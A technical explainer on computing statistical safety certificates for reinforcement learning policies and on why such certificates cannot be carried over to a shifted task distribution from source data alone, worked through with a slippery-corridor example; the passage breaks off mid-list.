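# Extending a reinforcement learning policy's safety certificate to tasks from a different distribution

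## What a safety certificate states and which tasks it covers

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state or the probabilities for choosing among actions. Before a policy steers a vehicle or runs a paper mill, its users will want better evidence than a good average score in the simulator where it was trained. A safety certificate is one form of such evidence. To produce one, an engineer runs the trained policy in a sample of environments, records how well it does, and uses the results to compute a bound on how often it will do badly in untested environments.

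*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses "certificate" in a different sense, to mean a function over states that is learned from demonstrations. An agent scores poorly if its runs often violate the function's conditions. A statistical certificate requires only recorded runs of a fixed policy, not such a function.

### Tasks, rollouts and the threshold

A task is one complete environment, defined formally as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the dynamics) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. Tasks usually come in families whose members differ in a few numbers. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that makes such numbers adjustable in well-known simulated environments. They include gravity, friction,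 the mass of an object and the length of a pole that a moving cart must balance. Of the benchmark's 131 adjustable features, 98% change the dynamics and only 5% change the reward. Other families are harder to describe with a few numbers. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of medicine, where each patient is in effect a separate task because patients react differently to the same treatment.

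A certificate treats tasks as random draws. The distribution that produced the tested tasks is the source distribution, $D$. The engineer must be able to sample from $D$ but need not know its shape.

A rollout is one recorded run of the policy in one task. Two rollouts in the same task can end differently because the dynamics involve chance, so the task performance $J$ is defined as the policy's expected score over all the runs it might produce in that task. The score can be a total reward. In safety work it is often 1 for a run that finishes without an accident and 0 otherwise, which makes $J$ the probability of finishing without an accident. The user also picks a threshold $B$, the lowest task performance they will accept. This choice depends on how serious an accident would be, so no statistical method can supply it.

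Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, define the safety of a policy as the probability that a task drawn from $D$ has $J$ at or above $B$. Their certificate bounds this probability from below, which amounts to an upper limit on the share of tasks where the policy falls short. That limit is the failure rate $\varepsilon$, and it comes with a confidence $1-\delta$. In one sentence: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data collected, the policy will reach the threshold in a new task from $D$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. As a formula, with $\pi$ for the policy and $M$ for a task:

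$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\;\Pr_{M\sim D}\big[J_M(\pi)\ge B\big]\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon\;\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

The user chooses $B$ and $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ comes out of a calculation on the rollouts.

### A corridor with a slippery floor

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the formula with a very small family of tasks. An agent stands at the left end of a corridor and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right end. At every step it may slip, with probability $p$, and a slip ends the run. The best policy is obvious: always move right. The agent then has to survive five steps, so its probability of success is

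$$J=(1-p)^5$$

Each task is a corridor identified by its slip probability $p$. A corridor with $p=0.02$ gives $J\approx 0.904$, and one with $p=0.10$ gives $J\approx 0.590$. With a threshold of $B=0.8$, a corridor passes when $p\le 1-0.8^{1/5}$, or about 0.0436.

In their version, $p$ follows a mixture of bell curves. They sampled 250 corridors, ran the policy a thousand times in each, and computed certificates at 99% confidence for every possible threshold. Because they had chosen the distribution, they could also calculate the true safety at each threshold, and the certified values stayed below it but fairly close. A simpler distribution, with $p=0.02$ in 90% of corridors and $p=0.10$ in the other 10%, can be worked out by hand. At $B=0.8$, its true share of failing tasks is exactly 10%.

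Suppose that an engineer who does not know these proportions tests a sample of corridors and obtains $\varepsilon=0.15$ with $\delta=0.01$. The 0.15 means that at most 15% of the corridors $D$ produces are too slippery for this policy. The 0.01 means that there is at most a 1% chance of drawing a sample with so few slippery corridors that the computed $\varepsilon$ falls below the true 10%, which would make the certificate false. If a hundred engineers each drew their own sample and followed the same procedure, we would expect at most one to get a false certificate. The true share of slippery corridors is the same for all of them, and only the computed $\varepsilon$ varies. Each certificate is either true or false, so the 99% describes how reliably the procedure produces true certificates, not the probability that the policy is safe.

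*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing policies whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret, makes the same distinction between confidence and the tolerated failure rate. Confidence concerns the uncertainty of estimating from a finite sample, while the tolerated failure rate expresses how much risk the operator will accept. More data can bring $\varepsilon$ down towards 10% or allow a smaller $\delta$, but a true certificate below 10% requires a better policy or a lower threshold.

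$J$ includes a further source of chance. Even in a corridor that passes comfortably, with $p=0.02$, the agent slips in nearly one run out of ten, so $\varepsilon=0.15$ does not mean that at most 15% of runs end in an accident.

### Average performance, share of tasks, next episode

People who ask for a guarantee may want one on the average of $J$ over tasks, the share of tasks in which $J$ reaches $B$, or the outcome of a single future episode (one run in one new task). The formula above bounds the second of these.

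In the crude source the average performance is $0.9\times 0.904+0.1\times 0.590\approx 0.873$, and the share of passing tasks is 0.9. In a second source, where every corridor has $p=0.027$, the average is nearly the same, 0.872, but every task passes. This difference matters a great deal to someone who moves into one corridor and stays there for years, but the average doesn't distinguish the two sources. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, address the same problem outside reinforcement learning, in systems that answer only when a prediction looks trustworthy. The gate that decides when to answer may be safe on average but unsafe for a particular tool or group of patients, so they certify each group separately.

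One can convert a bound on the share of tasks that succeed into a bound on the average score, or the reverse, but either conversion loses information. If at least 85% of tasks have $J\ge 0.8$, and no task can score below zero, the average is at least $0.85\times 0.8=0.68$. Converting an average into a share gives a weaker bound. An average of 0.873 is 0.127 below a perfect score, and each failing task falls short by more than 0.2, so up to about $0.127/0.2$, or 64%, of tasks could fail. A bound on the share also doesn't limit how badly the failing tasks fail. The slippery corridors could have $J=0.79$ or $J=0$, and $\varepsilon$ would be the same.

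The requirement for the next episode is that the score of one run reach some level $t$, where both the task and the run are random. If scores are 0 or 1, the probability of success in the next episode equals the average of $J$, here 0.873. If scores are graded, the average does not determine the probability of success. An average return of 500 may mean 500 every time, or 1,000 half the time and 0 otherwise.

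Schnitzer and colleagues tie the choice between certifying the share of tasks and certifying the next episode to how the policy will be used. A robot that works in a new warehouse for months may slip now and then, and its owner cares whether long-run throughput is acceptable, so it is natural to certify the share of tasks. A medical decision may have no second run, so the next episode is the one that matters. The choice also affects how much of the data can be used. Standard bounds for the next episode need independent pairs of task and run, but runs in the same corridor share that corridor's slip probability. With 250 corridors and a thousand runs in each, such a bound can therefore use only one run per corridor, or 250 in total. A certificate for the share of tasks uses all 250,000 runs, because repeated runs give a precise estimate of $J$ in each corridor.

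### What the certificate takes for granted

Everything so far concerns new tasks from $D$. The calculation assumes that the tested tasks were drawn independently from $D$ and that the next task will be too. Two hundred and fifty corridors in the same building, all waxed on the same morning, would not be independent draws from $D$.

Nor would a set of test cases chosen because they looked dangerous. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, a certification method for industrial processes such as papermaking, do search on purpose for operating conditions close to the edge of failure. But they keep those conditions out of the final calibration, since they would over-represent rare stresses, and they draw fresh ones from a distribution written down beforehand. That distribution is the first entry in what they call a deployment contract. The other entries are the highest acceptable failure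 probability, an error level, and a conventional controller to fall back on when the evidence is inconclusive. In their experiments the contract distribution is 70% normal operation and 30% stress, and the guarantee holds relative to that contract. (Their error level is not quite $\delta$. It limits how often the method approves an unsafe policy when policies themselves come at random from a common pool, whereas $\delta$ concerns one fixed policy.)

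Papers in this literature normally assume a single distribution. In *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021) give probabilistic guarantees for unseen MDPs "sampled from the same distribution" as the training ones. In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) note that earlier work on their type of bound, which certifies controllers learned from data, typically assumes that the training and deployment distributions match.

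GS and colleagues tested a policy on SafetyPointGoal, a simulated navigation problem with a limit on safety violations. They counted an episode as failed if the agent missed the goal or exceeded the limit. Without noise, the policy failed in 2.9% of 10,000 episodes. The upper bound on its failure probability was 3.3%, below the permitted 5%, so it passed. Adding moderate random noise to its actions made almost no difference, but when the same noise also affected its observations, it failed in 68% of episodes. The original certificate is still correct for episodes without noise.

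### How the target can differ from the source

The target distribution, $D'$, is the distribution of tasks that the policy will meet in use. The support of a distribution is the set of tasks it can produce. The support of the crude source above consists of two corridors, $p=0.02$ and $p=0.10$. A target can differ from a source in four ways, which need different repairs.

**Known tasks in new proportions.** The target distribution may contain the same two corridors, but in equal proportions. Each recorded rollout still represents its own corridor accurately, but the share of failing tasks rises from 10% to 50%, more than three times the engineer's limit of $\varepsilon=0.15$.

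The target may include tasks outside the source's support, such as a corridor with $p=0.15$, where $J$ is about 0.44, or one with $p=0.05$. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows a common usage in which a test within the range of the training values measures interpolation and a test outside it measures extrapolation. By that usage, $p=0.05$ is interpolation because it falls between 0.02 and 0.10, but the source still cannot produce that task, so no rollout gives direct evidence about it. Kirk and colleagues mention self-driving vehicles that train only in certain cities or weather and then have to operate in others.

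**Changed dynamics.** An engineer who moves from a simulator to a physical machine may keep the same list of tasks but find that each behaves differently. The corridor simulated with $p=0.02$ may have a real floor where the agent slips with probability 0.05. Its $J$ then drops from 0.904 to 0.774, and nine tenths of the tasks that passed in simulation now fail along with the rest. In Kirk and colleagues' formalism, this is a case of unsampled tasks, with some contexts belonging to simulation and others to reality. The practical difference is that an engineer can quickly test a missing slip probability by entering it into the simulator, but can't test an error in the simulator itself that way.

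The policy may change while the tasks stay the same, for instance because someone trains it further on the target. Suppose the altered policy retraces four steps and needs thirteen in all. With $p=0.02$, its success probability is $0.98^{13}\approx 0.77$, and corridors that used to pass now fail. The old rollouts no longer describe the policy's behavior. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which deals with controllers revised in rounds, states formally that a bound calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, because the distribution of trajectories has changed. Kirk and colleagues expect that verification would probably have to be repeated after every update, and they count this as a reason to prefer a policy that needs no updates.

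A real deployment can combine several of these. A delivery robot may leave the simulator, arrive in a city with steeper streets than any it was tested on, and receive further training there. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulator to reality to future work, and suggest building a measured amount of distribution shift into the guarantee. The guarantee needs some such addition because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, it is easy to construct families of tasks where success on the old tasks does not help with the new ones. When source and target differ, we therefore need to know what must replace the assumption of a common distribution and how much of the original guarantee remains.

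## Computing the certificate on the source tasks

Extending a certificate to a new distribution requires a valid one for the source distribution. The probability theory is elementary, but the steps must follow a fixed order.

### Split, train, test

Kostas and colleagues turned that order into a template. The engineer starts with a set of tasks drawn from $D$ and then takes four steps:

1. Split the tasks at random into a training set and a test set.
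2. Train a policy on the training set, by any method and for any length of time.
3. Freeze the policy, run it in the test tasks, and compute a lower bound on its safety at confidence $1-\delta$.
4. If the bound reaches the required level, return the policy. If not, return "no solution found".

Algorithms of this type are called Seldonian. They guarantee that the probability of returning an unsafe policy is at most $\delta$, under whatever definition of safety the user supplies. Returning "no solution found" never violates this guarantee, so a procedure that always did so would satisfy it but be useless. This result also doesn't show that the policy is bad, because often the cause is too few test tasks.

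Tasks in the test set can't be used to improve the policy. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) divides 600 sampled tasks equally between training and testing in most of its experiments.

### The simplest case by hand

Suppose the engineer can tell without error whether $J$ reaches $B$ in each test task, and all $n$ tasks pass. If the true share of failing tasks were $\varepsilon$, then $n$ independent draws would all pass with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A larger share would make a perfect record even less likely. The engineer can therefore certify any $\varepsilon$ for which

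$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

At 99% confidence, certifying $\varepsilon=5\%$ takes 90 tasks without a failure, and $\varepsilon=1\%$ takes 459. No test of this kind can do it with fewer, however good the policy is. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is roughly $3/n$, a rule that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives for robot trials. Twenty successes in a row are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 13.9%, or almost one in seven, and 50 with a rate of 5.8%.

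When $k$ of the $n$ tasks fail, the Clopper–Pearson method takes as $\varepsilon$ the failure share at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=\delta$$

With $k=0$ this is the formula above. If 25 of 250 corridors are too slippery, it gives $\varepsilon\approx 0.15$ at 99% confidence, the value in the earlier corridor example. GS and colleagues calculated how many trials it takes to certify a 5% failure limit at 90% confidence. With no failures, 45 trials are enough, but one failure raises the number to 77, ten to 306 and a hundred to 2,275. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4%, and most of the trials are needed to distinguish that from 5%.

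### Why the test tasks must be new to the policy

The calculation assumes that the test tasks are drawn independently and did not influence the policy. The training tasks don't meet this condition, because training favors policies that happen to do well on them.

A policy with a true failure rate just over 5% has about a 1% chance of passing 90 random tasks, which is the error that the 99% certificate allows. But among 500 such policies that fail in unrelated tasks, the chance that at least one passes all 90 is above 99%. A training method that keeps the candidate with the best record will almost always select a policy with no observed failures, and the formula would then certify it even though it does not meet the limit. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 500 policies, but their failures overlap a good deal, so the size of the error is hard to calculate.

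The same leak opens if the template returns "no solution found" and the engineer retrains and tries again on the same test tasks. Each attempt is another chance for a bad policy to get lucky, and the engineer also learns from the first result. A fresh test set solves the second problem. To solve the first, the engineer can divide $\delta$ by a number of attempts set in advance. Ten attempts at an overall $\delta$ of 0.01 leave 0.001 for each, and a perfect record then has to cover 135 tasks instead of 90 for $\varepsilon=5\%$. (PAC-Bayes bounds can reuse training tasks, but they add a penalty for how much the training data shaped the policy.)

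### Bounds on the average and on the worst tasks

Kostas and colleagues allow definitions of safety other than the share of passing tasks. The user may require a minimum average of $J$ over tasks, or a minimum CVaR, which is the average of $J$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks. Each definition needs its own bounding function for step 3. Let $J_1,\dots,J_n$ be the performances in the test tasks, which we assume for now are known exactly. They have mean $\bar J$ and sample standard deviation $s$, and their possible values range from $a$ to $b$.

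Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the average that holds for any distribution on that range:

$$\bar J-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Student's t-test gives a bound that is usually much closer to $\bar J$:

$$\bar J-\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of Student's distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This bound assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is exactly true only if $J$ is normally distributed and approximately true if $n$ is large.

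For CVaR, Kostas and colleagues use a bound that Thomas and Learned-Miller published in 2019. Sort the performances from worst to best as $J_{(1)}\le\dots\le J_{(n)}$ and set $J_{(0)}=a$. Then, for $\delta\le 0.5$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\;\ge\;a+\frac1\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(J_{(i+1)}-J_{(i)}\big)\left(\alpha-\frac in-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)^{\!+}$$

where the raised plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The square root comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of $J$ can lie from the true one at any point. The bound assumes the worst case within that limit: it takes a share of tasks equal to the square root away from the top of the sample and gives them all the lowest possible score, $a$. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains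 the bound in this way, as the CVaR of a deliberately pessimistic distribution. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) calls it the state of the art and derives it as a special case of a more general result.

The corridor example shows how much these bounds differ. Take 100 corridors from the crude source, 90 with $J=0.904$ and 10 with $J=0.590$, and let $\delta=0.1$. The sample average is 0.873. Hoeffding's bound is 0.765 and the t-test's is 0.860. The CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 0.747, since half of the worst fifth are slippery corridors, but its bound is only 0.27. The bound is this low because the square root is 0.107 when $n=100$, so more than half of the worst fifth is given a score of zero. With 1,000 corridors in the same proportions, the bound rises to 0.59. Below 29 tasks, all of the worst fifth is given a zero and the bound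 guarantees nothing. The CVaR bound needs more tasks, but it limits how badly the failing tasks can fail and gives some protection if the proportions of tasks later change.

With few tasks, the t-test's bound can be false far more often than $\delta$ permits. The probability that ten corridors from the crude source include no slippery one is $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. The standard deviation is then zero, and the lower bound is 0.904, which is above the true average of 0.873. The certificate would be false in about 35% of trials, although $\delta=0.1$ permits only 10%. A t-test on a small sample is therefore a weak basis for a certificate, because the rare disasters that a safety test should detect also make the bell curve a poor approximation.

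### When performance is itself an estimate

So far we have assumed that $J$ is known exactly in every test task. That is realistic in the corridor, where $J=(1-p)^5$, but nobody has such a formula for a walking robot. Schnitzer and colleagues instead estimate $J$ from $m$ rollouts per task and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the final certificate.

For each test task they compute a lower bound $\tilde J$ that exceeds the true $J$ with probability at most $\beta$. If each rollout simply succeeds or fails, and $s$ of the $m$ succeed, they use Clopper–Pearson again:

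$$\tilde J=\text{the }\beta\text{-quantile of the distribution }\mathrm{Beta}(s,\;m-s+1)$$

For graded scores between $a$ and $b$ with sample mean $\hat J$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\tilde J=\hat J-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}}$$

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance $\hat V$. With $\lambda$ as shorthand for $\ln(2/\beta)$, it is

$$\tilde J=\hat J-\sqrt{2\lambda\hat V/m}-\frac73\cdot\frac{\lambda\,(b-a)}{m-1}$$

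If $\beta=0.0001$ and 904 of 1,000 runs succeed in a corridor with $p=0.02$, Clopper–Pearson gives $\tilde J\approx 0.865$, which is above the threshold of 0.8. With 90 successes in 100 runs, it gives about 0.75, so the same good corridor would count as a failure. Empirical Bernstein is most useful when scores vary little. For example, if returns can range from 0 to 1,000 but have a standard deviation of 20, then with 1,000 rollouts the Hoeffding bound is 68 points below the mean and the empirical Bernstein bound is 26 points below it.

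Some tasks have no fixed end, so a rollout records only the beginning of a run. Schnitzer and colleagues handle these tasks by requiring a score that later steps cannot lower, such as whether the agent has reached its goal. The recorded part's score is then a lower bound on the score of the whole run.

### From bounds per task to one certificate

Theorem 5.1 in the paper combines these bounds, starting from the number $k(B)$ of test tasks in which $\tilde J$ is below the threshold $B$. The certificate treats all of these tasks as failures, including good tasks with too few rollouts.

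The other $n-k(B)$ tasks appear to pass, but any of their lower bounds may be wrong. The engineer could demand that all of them be right at once. With 200 tasks and $\beta=0.0001$, however, at least one is wrong with a probability of up to 2%, which already exceeds a $\delta$ of 1%. The theorem therefore requires only that at least $K$ of them be right, and allows for failure in all the remaining $n-K$ tasks. After a slight rearrangement, $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

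$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{n+1}-\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n-k(B),\,1-\beta)<K\big]$$

The left side is the Clopper–Pearson sum, with $n-K$ as the number of failures. On the right, the binomial probability is the chance that fewer than $K$ of the bounds hold, and it uses up part of the permitted error. Dividing by $n+1$ allows the engineer to try every value of $K$ from 0 to $n-k(B)$ after seeing the data and keep the smallest $\varepsilon$. However, the engineer must fix $\beta$ before looking at the rollouts.

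Suppose all 200 tasks have lower bounds above $B$, and $\delta=0.01$. The permitted error is $0.01/201$, or about 0.00005. With $\beta=0.0001$, the right side is negative for $K=200$ and $K=199$, so there is no solution for either, but $K=198$ works. A much smaller $\beta$ makes $K=200$ possible and hardly affects the bounds for single tasks, because they depend on $\beta$ only logarithmically or nearly so.

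| | $\tilde J$ for 904 successes in 1,000 runs | Best $K$ | Certified $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J$ known exactly | – | – | 2.3% |
| $\beta=10^{-4}$ | 0.865 | 198 | 7.2% |
| $\beta=10^{-7}$ | 0.848 | 200 | 5.1% |

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of about $\delta/n$, which gave nearly the best certificates in their experiments. In this example it would give about 7%, so a smaller $\beta$ is worth considering when most tasks pass by a wide margin. The paper's appendix states too weak a condition for the theorem's equation to have a solution. The condition requires at least $K$ bounds to be right with probability $1-\delta$, but the equation needs a probability of $1-\delta/(n+1)$. In the example, $K=199$ meets the appendix's condition, but the equation still has no solution.

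### How close the certificates come to the truth

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the theorem in four environments, all with $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$. In BridgeWorld, an agent on a grid crosses one of two slippery bridges. The slip probability is between 0.2 and 0.3 on the left bridge and between 0 and 0.2 on the right one, which is the longer route. Cheetah and Walker are simulated bodies that learn to move, and each task changes their mass and size. In Zones, a robot steers between colored areas, and each task is a logical formula that specifies which areas to reach and avoid, and in what order.

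The BridgeWorld data covered 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each. For the other three environments, the data ranged from 50 tasks with 100 rollouts each to 200 tasks with 1,000 each. The researchers approximated the true safety using 10 million trajectories per environment. The certified curves stayed below these reference curves in every case and came closest to them where safety was high, which is the region that matters for certification. In BridgeWorld, the certified curves correctly showed that the right bridge was safer. In Cheetah and Walker, the empirical Bernstein bound tended to be tightest with many rollouts, while a bound based on the DKW inequality was often tightest with few.

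Each curve is an average over ten repetitions, which is enough to show how tight a typical certificate is but not to confirm that fewer than 1% of certificates are false. The reader has to rely on the proof for that bound.

The researchers also compared their bounds with those from the 2024 method of Schnitzer, Abate and Parker. That method builds an interval model of each test task, which gives a range for every transition probability, and computes the policy's worst performance within those ranges. It can be quite accurate. Using 300 test tasks, it certified that a drone avoiding obstacles would succeed with a probability of at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of tasks, and only 0.3% of 1,000 fresh tasks fell short. But the method needs a finite set of states and prior knowledge of which transitions are possible, and it has to divide the permitted error for each task among all unknown transitions.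 The drone model has 86,912 transitions. If all were unknown, a permitted error of 0.0001 per task would leave about one in a billion for each transition.

In BridgeWorld, the bounds computed directly from rollouts were consistently tighter than those from interval models for the same data. On a larger grid, the interval bounds became much looser, while the direct bounds stayed about as close to the reference as before. Interval models remain useful for other purposes, such as describing dynamics that may change.

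All these checks used fresh tasks from the source distribution.

### Common errors

An engineer might run 250,000 rollouts on five corridors instead of spreading them over 250 corridors. This gives very accurate estimates of $J$ in those five corridors. But even with exact verdicts, five passes certify only $\varepsilon=60\%$ at 99% confidence, against 1.8% for 250 passes. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) likewise says that the evidence for a claim about how a robot hand handles unseen objects depends on the number of objects rather than the number of rollouts.

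Pooling the rollouts as if they were independent is worse, because the resulting bound can look excellent and still be false. Five corridors drawn from the crude source are all good with probability 0.59. The pooled success rate is then about 0.904, and Hoeffding's inequality with 250,000 observations gives a lower bound near 0.901. The true average over corridors is 0.873, so this "99%" certificate would be false more than half the time.

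Theorem 5.1 holds for a single threshold $B$ fixed before seeing the data. Schnitzer and colleagues plot the certificate for every $B$, but the 99% applies to each point separately, not to the whole curve. If an engineer reports the most attractive point after seeing the curve, the 99% no longer applies to it, because that point may look good only by chance.

The engineer can choose the threshold after seeing the results if it is the worst performance observed in $n$ tasks. The relation $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta$ still holds, provided that $J$ is known exactly. The 2024 interval method sets the threshold this way and corrects for estimated performance. It also lets the user discard the $k$ worst tasks to get a higher threshold at a larger $\varepsilon$, but the theorem covers only one $k$ at a time, so the user has to choose $k$ beforehand.

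To choose the threshold after seeing the results, the engineer needs a bound on the whole distribution of performance. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) constructs such bounds for robots that learn from human demonstrations. The DKW inequality gives a simple version that adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed share of failures at every threshold. At 99% confidence, reducing this addition to 5% takes 921 tasks. If the threshold is fixed in advance, 90 tasks without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5% with the same confidence.

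**Testing until the result is good enough.** GS and colleagues suggest adding trials in stages for as long as certification still looks feasible, instead of fixing a large number at the start. With their sample sizes, testing would stop after 45 trials with no failures, 77 with at most one, or 105 with at most two. Each stage alone wrongly passes a policy with a 5% failure rate about 10% of the time, and the chance that such a policy passes at any of the three stages is about 18%. Sequential tests correct for repeated looks at the data, so they allow early stopping without increasing the chance of a wrong pass. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot policies that cut the number of trials by up to 32%.

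**Dependent tasks.** *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. In a simulator, GS and colleagues avoid this by resetting before every episode and drawing a new starting state and new noise. Physical tasks are harder to separate. Suppose 90 corridors come from nine buildings, and all ten corridors in a building have the same floor. If the policy passes in all 90, the formula with $n=90$ gives a certified limit of $\varepsilon=5\%$. But the sample contains only nine independent floors, and $n=9$ gives $\varepsilon=40\%$.

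## Why source data alone cannot cover a different distribution

Suppose that slip probabilities range from 0 to 0.04 in source corridors and from 0.05 to 0.06 in target corridors. Then the policy's $J$ is at least $0.96^5\approx 0.815$ in every source corridor and at most $0.95^5\approx 0.774$ in every target corridor. At $B=0.8$, the policy passes in every source corridor and fails in every target corridor.

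An engineer who tests 90 source corridors and sees no failures can certify a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon=5\%$ at 99% confidence. With 4,603 corridors and no failures, the limit drops to 0.1%. Both certificates are correct for the source distribution, but the policy still fails in 100% of target corridors, and testing more source corridors would not reveal this.

In this family the engineer could discover the problem by putting $p=0.05$ into $J=(1-p)^5$. But the engineer would have to know that the formula still holds for $p$ above 0.04 and that the target floors are more slippery, and the rollouts contain neither fact.

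### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the engineer tests corridors in one building and will use the policy in another. Consider two possible worlds, one dry and one waxed, in which the tested building is the same but the second building differs. The second building's slip probabilities are between 0.01 and 0.02 in the dry world, where every corridor there passes, and between 0.05 and 0.06 in the waxed world, where every corridor there fails.

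Let $C$ be the share of passing corridors that some procedure certifies for the second building, using only rollouts from the tested one. A valid certificate may overstate the true share with probability at most $\delta$. In the waxed world the true share is zero, so $C$ may exceed zero with probability at most $\delta$. The rollouts have the same distribution in both worlds, and therefore so does $C$:

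$$\Pr_{\text{dry}}[C>0]=\Pr_{\text{waxed}}[C>0]\le\delta$$

So even in the dry world, where the policy is perfectly safe, a valid procedure must almost always certify nothing. This holds for any number of rollouts and any statistical method, including randomized ones. To do better, the engineer needs either data that would differ between the worlds, such as slip measurements from the second building, or an assumption that rules out the waxed world.

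### The limit $1-m$

Often the target is only partly new. Let $m$ be the share of target tasks that lie outside the source's support. The target's true safety is then

$$\Pr_{M\sim D'}[J_M\ge B]=(1-m)\,\Pr[J_M\ge B\mid\text{inside}]+m\,\Pr[J_M\ge B\mid\text{outside}]$$

where "inside" and "outside" refer to the source's support. Source data carry no information about the last probability, and in the worst world it is zero. Without further assumptions, no valid procedure can certify a safety above $1-m$, except with probability $\delta$. In other words, $\varepsilon$ cannot be smaller than $m$.

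If 10% of the corridors in the second building have a kind of floor that the source never produces, the engineer cannot certify less than $\varepsilon=10\%$ from source data alone. Suppose that the other 90% occur in the same proportions as in the source and that the engineer has certified a 95% pass rate for them. The certified safety is then $0.9\times 0.95=0.855$, which gives $\varepsilon=14.5\%$. More source corridors can bring $\varepsilon$ closer to 10%, but no finite number can reach it. If the proportions have changed too, the engineer also needs the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a task is under the target than under the source.

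The engineer must also get $m$ from outside the source data, because the rollouts are the same whether $m$ is 0, as in the dry world, or 1, as in the waxed world. The limit is even stricter for a certificate on CVaR. Once $m$ reaches $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks could all be new, and the bound falls to the lowest possible score.

In learning theory, *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives an error bound with a separate term for the part of the target distribution outside the source's support, and the term vanishes if the two supports coincide. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that methods which reweight source data by likelihood ratios do not apply when the source does not cover the target, and that such incomplete coverage is typical of high-dimensional problems.

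*Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the excess error of a learner that predicts labels. The proof compares two worlds that have the same source but opposite labels at one target point. If that point has probability $m$ under the target, the learner's excess error is at least $m/2$ in one of the worlds. The bound is $m/2$ rather than $m$ because a learner that guesses at random is right half the time. A fixed policy, by contrast, may fail in all the new tasks. The bound also holds when the label probabilities vary smoothly from point to point, for some finite limit on their steepness. An assumption that performance is smooth therefore helps the engineer only if it includes a specific limit on steepness.

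### Tasks too rare to appear in the sample

A task can lie inside the source's support and still be missing from the data. Suppose that one in a thousand source corridors is freshly waxed. A sample of 250 corridors contains none of these with probability $0.999^{250}\approx 0.78$. If the policy succeeds in all 250, the bound on its failure rate is $\varepsilon=1.8\%$, which holds for the source whether or not the policy fails on fresh wax. But if half of the target corridors are freshly waxed, the policy may fail in half of the target corridors.

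The two-worlds argument applies here with one small change, which is that the target consists entirely of freshly waxed corridors. These all pass in one world and all fail in the other. The data can differ between the worlds only if the sample includes such a corridor, which has probability 0.22. At $\delta=0.01$, a valid procedure can therefore certify something in the world where they pass at most 23% of the time.

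More source data does help here, but the engineer needs a lot of it. It takes 4,603 source corridors to have a 99% chance of seeing even one with fresh wax. Certifying $\varepsilon=5\%$ for the target takes 90 freshly waxed corridors without a failure, and collecting 90 from the source takes about 90,000 corridors on average, which is far more work than waxing 90 floors.

Rare events cause the same problem within a single environment. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot certify that an agent will reach its goal with probability 1 in an unknown MDP, because however large the sample, a transition into a trap may be too rare to appear in it. Certification becomes possible if the engineer knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities, but that bound has to come from outside the sample.

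### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of predictors that learn from labeled examples of one distribution and then have to work on another. The learner often receives unlabeled target examples as well. For an engineer, these would be descriptions of the target tasks without any rollouts. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible:

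- The unlabeled source and target examples have similar distributions.
- Some predictor in the class available to the learner makes few errors on both source and target.
- A given example has the same label probabilities in the source and the target. This is called covariate shift.

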